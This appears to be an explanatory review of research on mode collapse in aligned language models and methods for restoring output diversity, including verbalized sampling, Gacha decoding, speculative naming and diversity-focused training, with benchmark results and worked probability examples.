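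Zhang and colleagues also had two models write 1,000 competition mathematics problems with each method, then trained smaller models on the results. This test doesn't depend on embeddings or a judge's taste. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 32.8% before training. It fell to 30.6% with problems from direct prompting, and rose to 34.3% with a plain list and 36.1% with verbalized sampling. The variety was clearly useful here, and the plain list again achieved about two-thirds of verbalized sampling's improvement over direct prompting.

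### The same prompt at different stages of training

On the Tulu 3 checkpoints, direct prompting kept only 24% of the base model's diversity after DPO, while verbalized sampling kept 66.8%. The diversity score for verbalized sampling stayed at around 30% at every training stage, while the scores for direct prompting and for a plain list fell between SFT and DPO. Verbalized sampling therefore offset nearly all of the loss from DPO, but not all of the earlier loss.

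Some of the missing third may not be worth recovering. If, for example, a quarter of the base model's diversity came from unusable text, verbalized sampling would have recovered nearly 90% of the rest.

But the 66.8% figure compares only amounts of variety, so it doesn't mean that the model recovered two-thirds of the base model's distribution. A list can be more varied than the distribution it is supposed to reproduce. In the example of five coffee jokes with base probabilities from 0.30 to 0.10, two separate requests to the base model would return the same joke 22.5% of the time, while a list of all five never repeats one. Aligned models similarly avoid repeats when they list random numbers.

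### Do the stated probabilities mean anything?

For some factual questions, the probabilities a model states are close to how often each answer appears in training text. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities and averaged the numbers over ten trials. The averages had a KL divergence of 0.12 from the states' frequencies in the RedPajama training text. Direct prompting mostly returned California and Texas.

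A list of states is an easy case because the possible answers are few and well known, and the model may have learned roughly how prominent each one is. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes that the paper's calibration checks used closed sets of this kind, such as states, countries and programming languages. The 0.18 beside a joke can't be checked in the same way, because nobody can count how often each possible coffee joke occurs in a corpus.

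*CogGym* (2026) covers a wider range of questions by comparing people and models on cognitive experiments. It tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in two ways, by asking it to predict how people's answers would be distributed and by running it ten times on the question itself. On text experiments, the predicted distributions had a median divergence from people's answers of 0.11, compared with 0.29 for the repeated runs. The gap was smaller on video experiments, at 0.23 compared with 0.34. Some of the difference arises because ten runs give only a coarse picture of a distribution. The paper also points out that the two methods measure different things, since the first asks for a prediction about people and the second records the model's own answers. Jang and colleagues' survey results show the same difference between describing a population and acting as its members.

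Other results are less encouraging. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) had models share probabilities while working together and found that their stated probabilities were overconfident. For GPT-4.1-mini, counting the answers in repeated samples gave better-calibrated probabilities than asking for them, but for the newer GPT-5.4-nano, the stated probabilities were comparatively better calibrated. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asked models for probabilities over travel destinations and examined whether the numbers were reproducible. It did not examine whether they were accurate, and a model can give the same wrong distribution every time.

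Asking a model for low-probability responses can increase variety even if the probabilities it states are inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for responses with probabilities below a given threshold, and diversity rose as they lowered the threshold from 1 to 0.001. A phrase like "below 0.01" apparently works as a request for something unusual. Nik Khah and Bahreini found no such effect with Zephyr, a much smaller model.

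### Tests by other researchers

Two independent groups compared verbalized sampling with a plain list in 2026, and neither found that the probabilities brought a consistent advantage.

In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to list every answer they could think of. The researchers left verbalized sampling, which also asks for probabilities, out of their main experiments because it did about as well as the plain request or worse. In one reported comparison, Llama 3.1 8B covered 92.4% of the valid answers in 100 attempts with the plain request and 93.8% with verbalized sampling.

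They also measured the drawbacks of lists. The next table shows averages for 50 answers to each of a set of real chatbot requests, with a model picked at random for each request. A reward model rated quality from 1 to 10.

| Answers per request | Different answers out of 50 | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| One | 13.7 | 4.9 |
| Two | 18.3 | 4.5 |
| As many as possible | 27.8 | 3.7 |

Lists doubled the number of different answers but lowered their average quality by a quarter, and answers late in a list were worse than early ones. On another set of questions, the average length of an answer fell from 49.3 to 17.1. Common diversity metrics favour short texts, as Mozo Quesada and colleagues report from work by Deshpande and colleagues, so some of the variety that lists seem to recover could come from shorter answers.

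In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and collected up to 512 answers per prompt. To keep bad answers from counting as variety, they ignored any answer whose quality was below 95% of the average for direct prompting. A plain list often beat verbalized sampling and every other existing method they tried, contrary to Zhang and colleagues' results. Geng and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. They tuned the number of answers per list, and they collected many more answers than the 30 or so in earlier tests. The second reason fits the problem of repeated lists, since counting distinct answers among hundreds reveals repetition that a score based on six lists can miss.

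Gacha decoding gets its randomness from outside the model. The model first decides which choices will shape a story, such as its setting, main character and point of view. It then lists options for the first choice, and a random number generator picks one. This repeats for each remaining choice, with the model listing options based on the earlier picks, until the plan is complete. If the generator picks ancient Rome as the setting, the next list may include gladiators, who might never have appeared in a list of complete plots. When asked for a horror story about a Singapore apartment, Claude wrote several stories in the second person with this method and none with any other.

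With Claude Opus 4.8 on open-ended chat requests, about 55 answers from Gacha decoding were as varied as 256 from plain lists, and roughly 12 Gacha answers were as varied as 256 from verbalized sampling. The method's inventors reported these figures. They overstate the reduction in computation because they count only finished answers, each of which takes several rounds of listing and choosing. The method also gives every listed option the same chance of being chosen. That suits a writer who wants ideas, but it would give a simulated population the wrong proportions unless the real ones were equal.

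### Banned names and their replacements

Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested bans and other ways to reduce repeated names on 20 models and 44,782 stories. Banning the names a model used most made those names rarer, but other names began to repeat in their place. The models also used more invented names, and the share of names found in civil registries fell by more than half.

A sharpened distribution would behave this way. With γ = 5, joke A of the five coffee jokes has a probability of 0.64 and joke B has 0.26. If the user bans joke A and the other probabilities rise in proportion, joke B's probability becomes 0.71. Two jokes drawn at random then match 56% of the time instead of 48%, so the ban makes the model more repetitive. Any distribution with a similar shape would do the same, whatever produced it. Negative prompting may fail on stories for this reason, if a model told to avoid its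 most likely plot moves to the next most likely one.

The remedy that worked, which Mozo Quesada and colleagues call speculative naming, keeps a record across stories. The model first writes a story with placeholders for the characters. It then proposes several sets of names with a probability for each set, as in verbalized sampling. A program picks set *i* with a probability proportional to

$$\hat p_i\,e^{-\lambda s_i}$$

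where $\hat p_i$ is the stated probability, $s_i$ measures how often the names in the set have already appeared in the model's stories, and λ controls how strongly the program avoids repetition. Suppose the model gives one set a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, but the first contains a name that 20% of its characters have had. With λ at 10 and no repetition in the second set, the program picks the second set 83% of the time.

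The chance that two characters share a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%, equivalent to going from about 14 equally common names to 250. The names stayed nearly as natural as before. Writing with placeholders and choosing from proposed sets reduced the chance by 89% on average, and adding the record of earlier names brought the reduction to 95%. The models could evidently produce plenty of suitable names. But a story with a fresh name can still have an overused subject, such as a lighthouse keeper, and names are unusually easy to replace because each is chosen once and then used throughout the text.

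### Training for variety

Several groups have tried to change the model rather than the prompt, so that it gives varied answers to a single ordinary request.

Diverse Preference Optimization, by Lanchantin and colleagues, changes the preference data. According to Mozo Quesada and colleagues, it chooses preference pairs by rarity and quality, so that DPO makes good but unusual answers more likely and common ones less likely. Chung and colleagues keep the pairs but change the DPO loss. According to Sumita and colleagues, this method weights the loss by the embedding distance between the model's responses and reference answers, which should give unusual answers more influence.

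In the formula for preference training, both methods act like a negative typicality bias, α. Equally good jokes become equally likely when α equals −β, and quality is at risk when α falls below that. With β at 0.1 and α at −0.2, a joke that was a thousand times less likely than another before training would become the more likely of the two even if it were worse by up to 0.69, a difference large enough for unbiased raters to prefer the better joke two times out of three. The methods therefore depend on a good test of quality, which is hard to get for creative writing. Even if they work, that wouldn't confirm the typicality theory, because rewarding unusual answers would restore variety whatever had removed it.

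In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) use a base model to supply the variety. They start with an existing method in which two models take turns writing a text. The aligned model writes punctuation and the more predictable tokens, and the base model takes over where many continuations are possible. They put special markers around the base model's passages and fine-tune the aligned model on 12,000 such texts. The fine-tuned model learns to insert the markers itself and to write more freely after an opening marker, so it no longer needs the base model.

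The table compares stories from the aligned models before and after this training. A language model rated the stories' relevance to the prompt, and a reward model trained on human preferences rated the writing.

| Model | Vendi score | Relevance (1–5) | Writing quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.91 → 4.75 | 3.99 → 3.39 | 5.93 → 6.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.68 → 4.17 | 4.26 → 3.84 | 6.17 → 6.42 |
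| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.36 → 3.36 | 4.91 → 4.31 | 5.84 → 6.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.26 → 3.93 | 3.36 → 3.02 | 6.56 → 6.90 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.52 → 3.29 | 4.76 → 4.01 | 7.39 → 6.32 |

Variety rose in all five models, and people judged the new stories more creative in 70.3% of comparisons with the aligned models' stories. Relevance fell in every model, and the largest Qwen3 model also wrote worse, although Sahu and colleagues say the method doesn't sacrifice quality. Some of the extra variety may come from stories that drift away from the prompt. Training on the same texts without the markers also made most of the models more varied, but it usually lowered quality more, so the markers seem to help the model keep its two ways of writing separate.

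Sumita and colleagues combined an aligned model with its base model without any training. Both models have the same number of layers, stacked in order. The merged model used the first *i* layers of the aligned model and the remaining layers of the base model. They tried every *i* for Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, both with about 7 billion parameters. As they took more layers from the aligned model, the variety in meaning generally moved from the base model's level towards the aligned model's. For almost every *i*, the merged model was more varied than the aligned one. In most settings it also offered a better compromise between variety and quality than adjusting the temperature did.

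They measured quality only in translation and summarisation, where a reference text shows what a good answer looks like. Their merged models wrote more varied stories, but those stories may not have been any good. At some values of *i*, merged Qwen2.5 models wrote more varied stories than the base model did, which could be a sign of incoherence. The method needs the weights of both models, so it works only for open ones. Merging an SFT checkpoint with a DPO checkpoint of the same model could also help locate the cause of collapse, since it would separate the effects of the two stages.

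### Fine-tuning on human answers

If a model collapsed because of its training data, training it on better examples should restore its variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, from September 2026, tests this with ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on people's answers. It measures variety by the chance that two answers to the same prompt match, and divides the model's chance by the chance for people. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means its answers are too varied compared with people's.

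The researchers fine-tuned four aligned models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on three large social surveys. Three of the four started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough training data, the ratios for all four came close to 1 on every survey. They repeated the experiment with people's solutions to programming problems, using structural similarity instead of exact matches. These ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1.

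Limited data can leave a model too uniform. Suppose 60% of people answer yes, so two people give the same answer 52% of the time. Half of the models trained on small samples learn an 80/20 split between yes and no, and the other half learn 40/60. Their average share of yes answers is the correct 60%, but two answers from the same model match 68% of the time in the first group and 52% in the second, for an average of 60%. A model can also be too varied if it starts with an even split and has learned little from the data so far, because its answers then match only 50% of the time.

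The paper proves that the gap in matching between the model (*q*) and the people (*p*) has a limit:

$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

Here *C* is the chance of a match, or the average similarity of two answers. A model that has learned people's distribution well enough must therefore be about as varied as they are. This guarantee is useful for one-letter survey answers but not for stories, because the divergence adds up over a text. Even 0.01 per token comes to 3 over 300 tokens. The limit on the gap is then 1.7, which has no effect because the gap can never exceed 1.

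A model can match people's variety without matching their opinions, since one that reversed a 60/40 split would still have a perfect ratio. The study also didn't include creative writing, where copying people more closely might mean copying their weaker stories as well as their range. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that collapse is inherent in language models. They fit the view that the examples a model is trained on largely determine its variety, but they don't show that the original examples caused the collapse, because enough new data can reverse it whatever the cause.

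### What a successful remedy proves

When a new prompt brings back missing jokes, the model must still have been able to write them. Post-training had changed which joke it produced first without erasing the others, so the loss is less serious for users who know how to prompt for them.

Recovering the jokes with verbalized sampling doesn't show what had suppressed them. Zhang and colleagues' argument for the method assumes that the model has already collapsed onto the base model's most likely answer, but doesn't depend on why. The prompt should work equally well if the cause was narrow SFT examples or one answer's early lead during reinforcement learning.

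A model can give varied answers without having kept the base model's distribution internally. Gacha decoding produces variety even when the model always picks its most likely token, because the dice supply all the randomness. The model only has to list good options, and a more capable model might list some that its base version would hardly ever have written.

Researchers could check this by comparing jokes on one topic from a base model and from its SFT and DPO checkpoints, with direct prompting and with verbalized sampling. If verbalized sampling brings back the base model's jokes in similar proportions, the prompt is recovering variety that post-training had hidden. If the jokes are new, or all about equally common, the model is making up a varied list because the user asked for one. The closest test so far used US states, which came back in roughly the right proportions.
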